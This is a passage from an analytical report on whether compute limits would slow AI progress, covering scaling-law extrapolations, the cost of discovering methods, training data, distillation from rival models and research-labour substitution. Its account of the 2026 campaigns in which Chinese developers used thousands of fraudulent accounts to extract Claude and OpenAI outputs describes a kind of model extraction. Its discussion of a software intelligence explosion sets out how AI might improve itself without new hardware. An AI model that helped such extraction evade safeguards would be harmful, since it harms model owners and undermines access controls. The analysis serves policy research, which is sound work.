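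The comparison between developers also depends on which architecture is the baseline. If a leader trains with 10²² FLOP and a follower with 10²⁰, both using the same public Transformer, the leader has 100 times as much compute. But matching the leader's model with an LSTM would take about 450 times as much compute as matching the follower's. The published design has therefore improved the leader's position more than the follower's, although both got it free.

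These results rest on a long extrapolation. The LSTM experiments used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, and the conclusions concern training runs 100,000 times larger. If the difference between the two exponents were up to 25% smaller or larger, the total gain could be as low as 485 or as high as about 36,000, rather than 3,360, even if the curves still matched the measured results at 10¹⁶ FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues also acknowledge that better-tuned LSTMs might have scaled better.

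The share of the two scale-dependent changes is more reliable than the total, since they remained the majority in every version of this check. But that share covers only the methods the study counted. The study omits post-training, and the 3,360 excludes data and tokenizers (the programs that split text into tokens). Epoch AI finds the argument about scale persuasive but incomplete, noting that capabilities improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which better data would explain more easily.

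### What it costs to find a method

Barnett asked instead how much compute researchers used to develop the methods in today's models. For each of the 36 methods, he added up the compute used to train every model in the original paper, including those that served only for comparison. He also recorded the speed of the hardware. The two measures can differ widely. For example, a new way of dividing work among chips gives mathematically identical results, so researchers can test it in a few steps without training a whole model, but they need many chips. Nine of the 36 methods took a negligible number of operations.

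Developing the Transformer took little compute. Barnett estimated that the experiments in the original paper used 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, on a machine with less than a tenth of the speed of one H100. He calculated that researchers limited to eight H100s could have developed about half of the methods he studied, and that a limit equal to GPT-2's training compute would have had a similar effect. He concluded that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls on chips are unlikely to slow it in rival countries.

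The finding about eight H100s is weaker than it sounds because Barnett's table gives the hardware for only 23 of the 36 methods. Of those 23, 14 fit within the limit. Many of the methods without a hardware figure are recent and took a lot of compute. Eight methods in the table date from 2024, and seven of them took more than 6 × 10²² FLOP. Multi-head latent attention, a memory-saving method in DeepSeek's models, took 1.56 × 10²³ FLOP, which would take eight H100s almost two years at a third of their top speed.

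If the trend continues, developing a typical new method in 2028 will take about 1,000 H100s. Methods that need a significant amount of computation will typically take about 10²⁴ operations. Barnett thinks a limit around that level might slow progress, although it would be 10 to 100 times below what developers used to train frontier models in 2025.

His estimates also leave out failed experiments and much of the later work needed to show that a method still helps in large models. But the researchers were not trying to save compute and could probably have used less.

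### Cheap to discover, expensive to prove and use

Barnett and Gundlach measured different stages of progress in methods, so their findings on whether it depends on compute only seem to conflict. Barnett estimated how much compute the first experiments on an idea use, while Gundlach and colleagues estimated what the idea is worth once developers use it in large runs. A small group can invent a method and still be unable to show how well it works at scale, or to benefit much from it.

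The Chinchilla correction took much more compute to notice than the Transformer's advantage did. Gundlach's curves imply that the Transformer already had a large advantage over an LSTM at the scale of its first experiments. Kaplan's proportions are almost as good as Chinchilla's at that scale, so small experiments could easily have missed Kaplan's mistake. Hoffmann and colleagues used about 10²³ FLOP to find it, by Barnett's estimate, more than 2,000 times as much as the Transformer paper's experiments used.

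People disagree about how far researchers can rely on small experiments. A commenter on Josephson's essay on the forum LessWrong argued that a method needn't work equally well at every scale, as long as careful small trials can predict how well it will work in large ones. The commenter estimated that researchers found the Transformer, mixture-of-experts models and multi-query attention with experiments of about 10¹⁹ FLOP, some seven orders of magnitude below current frontier runs.

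Josephson answers a similar objection by noting that what leading companies call a small experiment now takes dozens or hundreds of H100s, more than most independent researchers can get. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who worked on GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale".

A follower can let the leader run the large trials and then copy the methods that work, if it can find out what they are. But it still needs enough compute to benefit from them.

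### Would research take another path under a limit?

All this evidence comes from a period when leading developers expected to have more compute every year. They had good reason to look for methods that would help in the next, larger run, which may partly explain why scale-dependent methods dominate. Barnett suggests that under a lasting limit on compute, researchers would run smaller experiments, abandon weak ideas sooner and perhaps turn to methods that suit smaller systems. Estimates of what they could achieve based on past progress at fixed compute would then be too low.

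DeepSeek is the nearest real example. Export controls restricted its access to the best chips, and it trained V3 in 2.8 million hours of chip time, while Meta used 30.8 million hours on faster chips for Llama 3.1 405B. But according to Josephson, DeepSeek's most helpful methods work best at large scale. Although DeepSeek had adapted to having fewer chips than its rivals, its experiments still needed far more compute than a strict moratorium might allow.

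University researchers have worked with little compute for years, but gains at small scale have been modest. Epoch AI similarly argues that if methods that bring large gains without more compute were easy to find, researchers would probably have found more of them already. This is only a partial test, because the companies with the most money and staff were working on other problems.

Forethought uses figures from the first version of Gundlach's paper to estimate how holding compute fixed would affect algorithmic efficiency. With growing compute, efficiency improved about 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025, doubling about every 7 months. At a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP, it would have improved 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months, and most of that gain came from the switch to the Transformer. Forethought adds that future methods may not resemble past ones, so the rate under a compute limit could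 be higher or lower.

The rate of algorithmic progress determines how long a fixed limit on training compute would hold. Forethought discusses a proposed international agreement that would cap training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP. The drafters assumed that methods improve threefold a year. At that pace, five years of research would let a developer within the cap match a model that takes 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP today, more than twice the 10²⁶ that the largest runs have probably passed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) summarises Gundlach's results as 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier. If methods improved 1.5-fold a year under the cap, the developer would reach the equivalent of only 7.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP after five years, and there would be less need to restrict research as well as chips.

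## Training data, and answers taken from rival models

Anyone can download most of the text that goes into a language model, so a lack of text alone keeps few developers from the frontier. Exercises made for training and records of how customers use a model are harder to get. A developer that is behind can partly replace them by training on a stronger model's answers. This probably cuts the compute it needs several-fold, but training on answers alone won't make its model better than the one that produced them.

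### Public text

A follower can get pre-training text from the web almost as easily as a leader can, and the groups behind Olmo and Apertus give away collections they have already cleaned. The quality of the collection makes a big difference, as Patel and Han's experiments with small models showed.

The supply of public text could still limit all developers at once. In 2022, Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI forecast that developers would probably use up the stock of high-quality text before 2026. In 2024, they estimated that the stock of usable public text was about 300 trillion tokens, and that developers would use it up between 2026 and 2032 if trends continued.

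The scaling laws give a sense of how far away that is. Chinchilla's developers used 20 tokens for each parameter, and at that ratio the rule C ≈ 6 × N × D becomes

C ≈ 0.3 × D²

A run of 10²⁶ FLOP then needs about 18 trillion tokens. A run that needed all 300 trillion would take 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP, 270 times as much compute. In practice developers use more text than this for a given amount of compute, because a small model trained for longer is cheaper to serve. Alibaba trained its Qwen2.5 models on up to 18 trillion tokens in 2024, although the largest had only 72 billion parameters.

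The 2022 forecast looks wrong, since 2026 is nearly over and models are still improving quickly. The later forecast could still prove right. Developers have filtered web text better, generated text with their own models and moved effort into post-training, which needs much less human text. They may have done some of this because good text was getting scarce, so continued progress doesn't prove that text is plentiful.

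### Text that someone owns

The owners of books, news archives and private forums can sue or refuse to sell. Anthropic paid $1.5 billion in 2025 to settle a lawsuit by authors who accused it of downloading their books from pirate libraries. *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) puts the settlement at about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books.

If a book has about 100,000 words, those works contain about 65 billion tokens, less than half a percent of the text in an 18-trillion-token run. Yet the settlement cost about three times what OpenAI spent on the final training runs of its released models in 2024, and more than ten times MiniMax's budget for research compute. The sum settled a legal claim, so it isn't a market price, and buying and scanning a copy of each book would have cost far less. Anthropic could also afford it, and now spends several times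 as much on computing every quarter.

Outsiders can't easily tell how much such text improves a model, because companies disclose especially little about their training data. Developers with money or a tolerance for legal risk have an advantage in getting text that others own, but there is no sign that this determines who leads.

### Material made for training

Post-training uses data created specifically for it. Developers pay experts to write example answers and rank a model's attempts. They also build reinforcement-learning environments, which combine a task with an automatic grader. A typical environment might contain a broken program and tests that pass once the model fixes it.

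Leading companies probably have their clearest data advantage in expert data and training environments. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from CNAS, a Washington think tank that wants stronger action against Chinese developers, describes China's industry for these as underdeveloped compared with the American one. But the material is easy to copy once someone has it. Toner's *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (April 2026) described a recent breach at Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American developers. Hackers took four terabytes of data, much of it probably usable for training.

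Models now produce a lot of this material themselves. Nathan Lambert, who worked on Olmo 3, thinks making such synthetic data is perhaps the most useful everyday method for improving a model. He says in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that his team made synthetic data using millions of GPU-hours on a government supercomputer, along with donated cloud credits. Olmo 3's set of worked answers came to 20 billion tokens. A shortage of made-for-training data therefore comes partly from a lack of compute.

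### Records of use

A company with many customers has records of what people ask for, where its model fails and which answers they accept. Competitors can't download these records, and a new company starts with none. The new company can attract users by charging little or nothing, but then part of the cost of getting the records is the cost of serving those users.

In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), Anthropic found that the Chinese phone maker Xiaomi had saved its own users' coding sessions and run them through Anthropic's model Claude to produce training data. Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi extended a free trial of its MiMo-V2-Pro model partly to collect such sessions. It also found that SenseTime, another Chinese company, had bought transcripts of other people's Claude conversations from data vendors.

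Developers' willingness to pay for these records shows that they value them, but not how much a model gains from them. Using the records also carries a legal risk. The Xiaomi sessions contained the names, contact details and company data of hundreds of people, and Anthropic thinks such practices probably break privacy laws.

### How distillation works

A developer that lacks expert answers or a large customer base can ask a better model to supply the missing material. Training on another model's outputs is legitimate in itself, and companies do it with their own models all the time. Google, for example, makes its cheap Gemini Flash models this way. Researchers call the stronger model the teacher and the one in training the student. The basic procedure has five steps:

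1. The developer writes or collects prompts that cover the skills it wants, such as mathematics problems or programming tasks.
2. The teacher answers them, ideally with its full chain of reasoning.
3. The developer discards bad answers, for example by checking the final number or running the code.
4. It trains the student to predict the remaining answers one token at a time, just as in pre-training.
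5. It tests the student and collects more answers where the student is weak.

In step 4, the algorithm adjusts the student's weights to reduce

loss = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where x is the prompt, yₜ is token number t of the teacher's answer, and p is the probability that the student gives to that token. The loss is low when the student would have been likely to write what the teacher wrote.

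The original form of distillation, which Google researchers described in 2015, transfers more information because the student learns the probabilities that the teacher gives to every possible next token. Lambert points out that a customer of a commercial model can't do this, because the service doesn't provide those probabilities.

According to CNAS, a teacher model can also clean training data and grade a student's attempts during reinforcement learning. Grading matters most where no simple test exists. A short program can check a sum, but judging whether the student has translated a large piece of software into another programming language without breaking anything requires a capable model.

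### DeepSeek-R1 and its students

DeepSeek gave the best-known public demonstration of training one model on another's answers in January 2025, when it used its reasoning model R1 to train several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. The training set had about 800,000 examples, which Epoch AI estimates at around 4 billion tokens. DeepSeek did not use reinforcement learning on the Qwen models at this stage. AIME and MATH are sets of mathematics problems, and GPQA is a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science.

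| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen2.5 student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen2.5 student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen2.5 student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen2.5 student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Active parameters are those a model uses for any one token. R1 has 671 billion parameters in total, so even the largest student model is about a twentieth of its full size.

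The distillation took very little compute. By the usual rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token, one pass over 4 billion tokens with a 32-billion-parameter model takes 6 × 32 × 10⁹ × 4 × 10⁹, or about 7.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Training R1 took about 5,000 times as much. But the student was already a good model. If Alibaba trained it on all 18 trillion tokens, that took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly as much as R1. DeepSeek added a skill to a model that Alibaba had used a lot of compute to train and then given away. Toner says that distillation can speed up or replace parts of a developer's training process but, unlike stealing the weights, can't copy a whole model.

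### Why one test overstates the gain

The smallest student comes much closer to its teacher on MATH than on GPQA. On MATH, it keeps 86% of the teacher's score with about a 25th of the active parameters. Each GPQA question has four options, so guessing earns 25%. The teacher scores 46.5 points above that level, the largest student 37.1 and the smallest 8.8, which is less than a fifth of the teacher's margin.

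MATH was nearly solved by then, so a much weaker model could come close to the top score. It also tests problem-solving methods, which a small model can learn from examples. Science questions depend more on knowing facts, and a small model has less room to store them. OpenAI's "mini" models, which the company is thought to distil from its larger ones, also tend to do worse on tasks that require recalling a lot of facts.

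A developer can widen the gap between a model's test scores and its general ability by choosing training prompts that resemble a particular test. The model then does well on that test but may be ordinary at other tasks. Distilled models are especially prone to this because a developer can so easily collect a teacher model's answers on one subject.

### Why reinforcement learning is still needed

A student model trained to imitate a teacher's transcripts learns what to do in situations the teacher got into. A weaker student makes mistakes the teacher would not have made, and the transcripts contain few examples of how to recover from them. This hardly matters for short tasks, but it matters much more for long ones. A student that went irrecoverably wrong at 2% of steps would finish a five-step task about 90% of the time, but a 50-step task only 36% of the time.

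Reinforcement learning helps here because the student model learns from its own mistakes. Interconnects explains that a rival's outputs can't replace this because the model in training has to generate the attempts itself, which takes most of the compute. A teacher model can write the tasks and grade the results, but the developer still needs chips, environments and software to run the attempts.

The models trained on R1's outputs show that imitation can teach a model a lot of mathematics, where answers are fairly short and easy to check. Today's commercially valuable skills, such as working for hours on a large program, are harder to transfer this way. Epoch AI therefore expects companies with little compute to need large-scale reinforcement learning of their own, however much they distil.

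### The accusations of 2026

American companies have accused Chinese developers of distilling their models without permission on a very large scale. OpenAI raised the matter privately after DeepSeek released R1. In February 2026 it accused DeepSeek, in a memo to a US House committee, of trying to "free-ride" on American capabilities, according to the Taipei Times (2026).

Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed over 16 million exchanges with Claude to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, through about 24,000 accounts that it described as fraudulent. In June, Anthropic wrote to two US senators about Alibaba. eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (2026) gives the figures in that letter as 28.8 million exchanges and almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. The September report raised the total to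 nearly 200 million exchanges.

| Developer | Exchanges disclosed in February | Exchanges disclosed in September | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | none | 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | none | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | none | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
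| MiniMax | 13 million | no count | |

The September counts cover different periods, so they don't show which company used Claude most heavily on a typical day. Alibaba's total also overlaps with the total in the June letter, so adding the two would count some exchanges twice.

Some exchanges served purposes other than giving a student model answers to copy. Zhipu used most of its requests to clean up reasoning it had already collected, and Alibaba also had Claude help with its research software and training environments. Anthropic found that Moonshot and DeepSeek had passed some of their customers' requests to Claude, presented Claude's answers as their own models' work, and kept exchanges for training. If that is right, the two companies were combining usage data with distillation.

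OpenAI followed at the end of September with *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, about an operation that began in early July. The operators wanted the internal reasoning that OpenAI's models use to work through a task, which the company withholds from customers. OpenAI linked the operation to Moonshot. Downing (2026), in *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, reports 16,000 extraction requests from 4,000 accounts, which is small compared with Anthropic's figures.

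### The replies

Most of the replies in press reports came from the Chinese government. Its embassy in Washington called an American accusation in April "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. The Commerce Ministry called the American claims "groundless and legally unsound", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026).

DeepSeek answered an earlier version of the charge, concerning OpenAI, in 2025, before Anthropic made its accusations. When DeepSeek published its work on R1 in *Nature*, its researchers told the reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning from OpenAI's models, though they accepted that its web data would have included some text written by AI. Alibaba's statement that claims against it had "no basis in fact or law" was about a different matter, the US government's listing of it as a Chinese military company.

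In July, the White House official Michael Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had used large-scale distillation of Claude Fable 5 for its new model Kimi K3 (Chow 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Researchers quickly objected that there was no public evidence for this, and some pointed to K3's own technical innovations (Shen 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). Anthropic's later account of Moonshot mostly concerns Claude Opus models, so the claim about Fable 5 still has little public support.

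Others accused Anthropic of hypocrisy because of how it had obtained books. That criticism is about who behaved fairly, and it doesn't show whether the exchanges took place. Anthropic's evidence comes from its own account records, which outsiders can't check. But it described the methods and dates in detail, and OpenAI and Google reported similar activity.

### How much the answers helped

In September the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA published a joint advisory on the Chinese campaigns. According to CyberScoop, they described distillation as "the core—not merely a supplement" of Chinese companies' development strategy. Toner had told the Senate in April that distillation was unlikely to be the main reason Chinese developers keep up, because their researchers are innovative and knowledge also leaks in other ways.

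The number of exchanges measures how much the companies wanted the data, not how much they gained from it, but the amounts are large enough to matter. Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange and estimated 150 to 400 billion tokens for the February campaigns, enough to improve a model's post-training noticeably. MiniMax and Moonshot collected nearly all of those tokens, and he expected DeepSeek's share to have a negligible effect.

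On the same assumption, the September total is 2 to 5 trillion tokens, at least 100 times Olmo 3's set of worked answers. DeepSeek's two weeks in July would have yielded 120 to 300 billion tokens, so Lambert's verdict on DeepSeek's earlier use no longer holds. These figures are on the high side, because much of an exchange with a coding agent consists of files and earlier messages that the agent resends each time.

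Measuring how much a model gains from a rival's answers would require training it twice, with and without them. CNAS estimates that this would cost hundreds of millions of dollars at full scale, and outsiders have neither the base models nor the data. Comparing finished models helps little. Chinese models come closer to American ones in programming and science than on abstract puzzles, but this could be because their developers trained on American models' answers in those subjects or because they worked harder on the skills that customers pay for.

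CNAS argues that capable companies in a fiercely competitive market would not take answers from rival models unless it helped them. That is a fair reason to think the practice has some benefit, but if the answers were cheap, even a modest benefit would make it worthwhile.

### Several-fold, but probably not tenfold

Epoch AI has made the most careful attempt to express the benefit of distillation in compute. On GPQA, models distilled from R1 matched models that had used several times as much pre-training compute. On MATH, they matched models that had used hundreds of times as much or more. Because the two results differ so widely, Epoch AI looked for cases where a distilled model kept about 95% of its performance across many subjects.

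Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. Its developers also made other improvements, so distillation (training on another model's answers) accounts for at most a sixfold reduction in tokens. OpenAI's mini models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models they were distilled from, yet people comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. Epoch AI's weak guess is that distillation reduces the compute needed several-fold, but not tenfold.

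The evidence is limited. One case is measured in tokens and the other in parameters, and neither measure converts directly into compute. In the OpenAI case, the same company owned the teacher and the student, so it could use the teacher's full probabilities and hidden reasoning. A follower that sees only a rival's finished answers should do worse.

The guess may also be too low, because it leaves out the gains from using a rival's model to grade attempts, clean data or write research code. DeepSeek trained R1 with perhaps a tenth of the compute behind OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model, and came close to it on some tests. But the figure for o1 is speculative, and DeepSeek had good methods of its own, so distillation alone can't explain the result.

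A saving of this size would shorten a follower's wait. Suppose a developer has a tenth of the compute that was used to reach a capability, and better methods cut the compute needed sixfold each year, as in Ho and colleagues' central estimate. The developer would have enough compute after about 15 months. If distillation also cut the requirement by a factor of four, the wait would fall to about six months. The true effect is probably smaller, because some of the measured improvement in methods already comes from models that learned from stronger ones.

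Distillation also shifts some of the computing onto someone else's chips. The follower pays for each answer, or has someone else pay, and doesn't need to build the cluster that produced it. Lambert calls distillation a shortcut to more compute, which suits companies that have money but can't buy enough chips.

### Access to a stronger model

If distillation is worth this much, a follower's progress depends partly on access to a stronger model, which the owner can refuse. Anthropic offers its Mythos models only to selected customers, and by September it had seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5. In October, according to EconoTimes, Anthropic said that new safeguards on its public models had left distillers with 90% to 99% less data. Reports of delays to new Chinese models followed in November, though the safeguards may not have caused the delays.

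Restrictions work only if every owner of a sufficiently strong model adopts them. Anthropic found that Zhipu gave up trying to learn hacking skills from Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, and turned to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model instead. Once one follower has trained a skill into its model and published the weights, others can train on that model's answers without permission. Owners also lose money by cutting off customers, and Lambert doubts that any leading company will stop selling access to its models for long.

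Access to a rival's model also isn't enough by itself. A follower still needs a good base model and chips for reinforcement learning. For a company that has both, answers from a stronger model may well be the most helpful input. A university group with few chips could query the best model all day and still not build a competitor.

The leader has no stronger model to ask, and even for a follower, copying has a ceiling that follows from the mathematics of step 4. Averaged over the teacher's answers, the student's loss equals

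H(T) + KL(T‖S)

H(T) depends only on how varied the teacher's answers are. KL(T‖S) measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's, and it is never below zero. The best training can do is reduce it to zero, where the student's probabilities match the teacher's exactly.

Filtering lets a student model get slightly ahead of its teacher. A teacher that solves a problem 30% of the time will get at least one of ten attempts right 97% of the time. If the developer keeps only the correct attempts and trains the student on them, the student may learn to solve such problems more reliably than the teacher does. Lambert gives an example from Anthropic, whose mid-sized Sonnet model was for a time better than its larger Opus model. He attributes this largely to good distillation from Opus.

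But the improvement comes from the checker, which tells right answers from wrong ones, rather than the teacher. If the teacher never solves a problem, there is no right answer to train the student on. The student then has to find a solution by its own trial and error, which again takes compute.

A moratorium that stopped the leaders would leave followers with today's models to learn from. Distillation could then bring followers close to the level at which the leaders had stopped, using less compute, but wouldn't take them much further. If distillation cuts the compute needed by a factor of four, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to reach independently would take 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP with a suitable teacher model. A compute limit meant to keep followers from reaching that capability would have to be below the smaller figure, unless the agreement also controlled access to the strongest models or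 the data taken from them.

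## Whether more researchers, human or AI, can take the place of compute

A developer with too few chips can try to compensate by hiring good researchers, who choose better experiments and find methods that need less compute. AI systems now do part of this work, so a company's research labour can grow much faster than hiring alone would allow. How much this helps depends on how far labour can replace compute. The only direct estimate from AI companies gives opposite results under different measures of the compute that researchers need.

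### A formula for research effort

Economists describe such trade-offs with a production function, a formula that gives the output from any combination of inputs. A common choice is the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function:

F = [γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

- F is research effort, the combined contribution of the two inputs.
- K is research compute, used mainly for experiments.
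- L is research labour.
- γ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight of compute.
- σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input replaces the other.

Set today's compute and labour both to 1 and γ to 0.5, so that research effort is also 1. Then let labour grow a thousandfold while compute stays fixed. If σ is 0.5, the inner exponent is −1 and

F = 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/1,000) ≈ 2.0

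The compute term stays at 0.5 however many researchers join, so effort can never more than double. If σ is 2, the inner exponent is ½ and

F = (0.5 + 0.5 × √1,000)² ≈ 266

At exactly σ = 1, the function becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ), and the same increase in labour raises effort about 32-fold. Effort has no ceiling in this case, but it grows more slowly than labour.

Research effort is not yet progress. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, modelled the speed at which algorithms improve as

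θ × A^φ × F^λ

where A is the quality of today's algorithms and θ is a constant. λ is at most 1, because people working in parallel partly duplicate each other's work. φ is below 1 if proportional improvements get harder to find as algorithms get better. Suppose AI can do everything a human researcher does, and better algorithms let the same chips run more copies of it. If σ is above 1, progress then accelerates explosively when φ + λ is greater than 1. At σ = 1 the condition is φ + (1−γ)λ > 1. If σ is below 1, compute holds effort under a ceiling and φ alone must exceed 1. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could then produce an explosion without any help from AI.

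### Two answers from the same 27 observations

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from what companies chose to buy. A company that minimises its costs spends until the last dollar on staff and the last dollar on compute add equally to research. With the CES function, this means

K/L = [γ/(1−γ) × w/r]^σ

where w is the wage and r the price of compute. If wages double relative to the price of compute, a company raises its compute per researcher 1.4-fold when σ is 0.5 and fourfold when σ is 2. The change in compute per employee as chips got cheaper therefore reveals σ.

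Whitfill and Wu had 27 observations, each covering one year between 2014 and 2024 at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or DeepSeek. They took staff numbers from the business database PitchBook, and training compute and chip rental prices from Epoch AI. Where financial statements gave no wages, they used job postings and salary websites.

Their baseline estimate of σ was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes. They then replaced research compute with the number of experiments a company can run near the size of its largest models:

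E = x × (research compute / training compute)

Here x is how many times smaller a trial can be and still be good enough. If a trial a thousandth of the size is enough, x is 1,000. In this version, the estimate of σ is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the company can also run more large experiments.

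The two versions give different answers because they price the same purchases differently. A unit of compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies shifted their spending towards compute, as buyers do when two things are substitutes. But training runs grew so fast that an experiment near frontier size became more expensive relative to wages. Companies still shifted their spending towards those experiments, which is what buyers do when they can't use labor instead.

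Whitfill and Wu point out that adding training compute to the regression should not have changed the result if the baseline were right. This favours the second version, but they can hardly test it with their data. They had no figures for research compute, so they used a press report about OpenAI's 2024 spending to assume that research compute was a third of training compute at every company in every year. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI in 2024 also implies a very different ratio, with final training runs taking only about a tenth of research and development compute.

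The baseline estimate is also fragile. When Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently, σ fell from above one to 0.89. Using only the 16 observations from 2020 onwards, they got 1.49 with a standard error of 0.67, too imprecise to rule out a value below one. These companies were also mostly adding compute faster than staff. Abundant AI labour would instead raise the ratio of labour to compute, and there is no data on that.

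In a later paper, Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call these findings inconclusive. They propose that companies randomly vary how much labour and compute each research team gets, then compare the teams' progress. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much faster they would advance with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

### Davidson's case, and where it is weak

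In a software intelligence explosion, AI would keep improving AI algorithms, faster and faster, without more hardware. Tom Davidson argued in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) that a shortage of compute probably would not stop such an explosion until its late stages.

Sceptics point to other industries, where economists usually find that labour and capital are complements. One study of American manufacturing estimated σ at about 0.7. Davidson uses ρ = (σ−1)/σ and reports that economic estimates of it range from −1.2 to −0.15. He treats F directly as the speed of progress. The table applies his formula with equal weights for labour and compute.

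| ρ | σ | Speed with 1,000 times the labour | Highest possible speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 2 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 32 | no limit |

Davidson objects to using these estimates partly because they often come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, while an explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude. That is a good reason to distrust the sceptics' numbers, but it means he has no data for his own either. He adds that σ tends to be higher over long periods, because firms reorganise around whichever input is plentiful, and that fast-thinking AI might reorganise research within days or weeks. But the AI would still have to test which new ways of working succeed, and some of those tests would need chips.

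He also expects AI researchers to become better as well as more numerous, which studies of ordinary workers don't measure. In a survey he cites, eight AI researchers estimated how much progress would speed up if all their colleagues were as good as the best one. Their median guess was sixfold. Better researchers can design more informative experiments and stop failing ones early. Sceptics reply that this gain runs out, because even researchers who choose every experiment well need more experiments each year now that the easy ideas have gone.

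Davidson's most important premise is that research needs experiments rather than compute as such. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. Sceptics reply that the important experiments are those near frontier size, which need more compute as the frontier advances. Davidson thinks researchers could extrapolate from smaller experiments. He also observes that for ten years the largest training runs have grown faster than the world's stock of AI chips. Fewer near-frontier experiments were therefore possible, yet algorithms kept improving.

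This is evidence against the idea that labour can't replace large experiments at all. It is weaker evidence against the more moderate view that labour can replace them only partly, because the number of researchers grew quickly over the same period and because measured progress includes the rising value of innovations that depend on scale.

Another premise is that the ceilings in the table are implausibly low. Davidson thinks a maximum speed below 10 times today's is implausible and one below 30 times is somewhat implausible, which excludes nearly all the economic estimates. He bases this on his own reasoning and on conversations with AI researchers about what unlimited labour could do. Someone who thinks experiments limit progress has little reason to accept his judgement, and Davidson concedes that a sceptic could defend a low ceiling.

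Finally, he argues that AI can improve by many routes, such as small-scale trials, better training data, or better software around the model, so a ceiling would have to block all of them. But a route can quickly stop producing gains. Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR test in which AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their gains levelled off after a few thousand dollars, while further spending on human labour kept producing improvements. The agents' results come from a single run.

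Davidson concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0. He gives a 10% to 40% chance that effective training compute could grow at least 100,000-fold in under a year on fixed hardware. He also thinks compute makes little difference early on if ρ is in that range. The table suggests otherwise, since a thousand times the labour makes research 10 times as fast if ρ is −0.2 and 32 times as fast if ρ is 0.

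### What AI researchers do in 2026

Companies are already adding AI labour on a large scale. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026, the company's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent time for every human workday. Before June, agents had worked less in total than humans. Experiments per active experimenter reached their highest level since OpenAI began tracking them in January 2025. OpenAI's compute also grew a lot in that time, so agents may not account for all of the increase.

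People still direct the agents' work. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and high-level planning was a tiny part of what agents produced. OpenAI expects compute to become a more important constraint as other bottlenecks ease.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's main codebase in May 2026. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. More code does not necessarily mean proportionally more research. Kwa, a researcher at METR, considered the case in which engineers cannot speed up their work other than coding. If they had spent half their time coding, even instant coding would then only double their output. The eightfold rise suggests that AI also speeds up other work, or that engineers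 now produce code they would once have skipped. Anthropic gives examples of such code, including 800 fixes that one engineer thought would have taken a person four years.

Staff estimates are no more reliable. In March 2026, 130 of Anthropic's research staff gave a median estimate that AI raised their output fourfold, but Anthropic expects the true figure to be lower. METR (2026) criticised the sample size and framing of a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report, and noted that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

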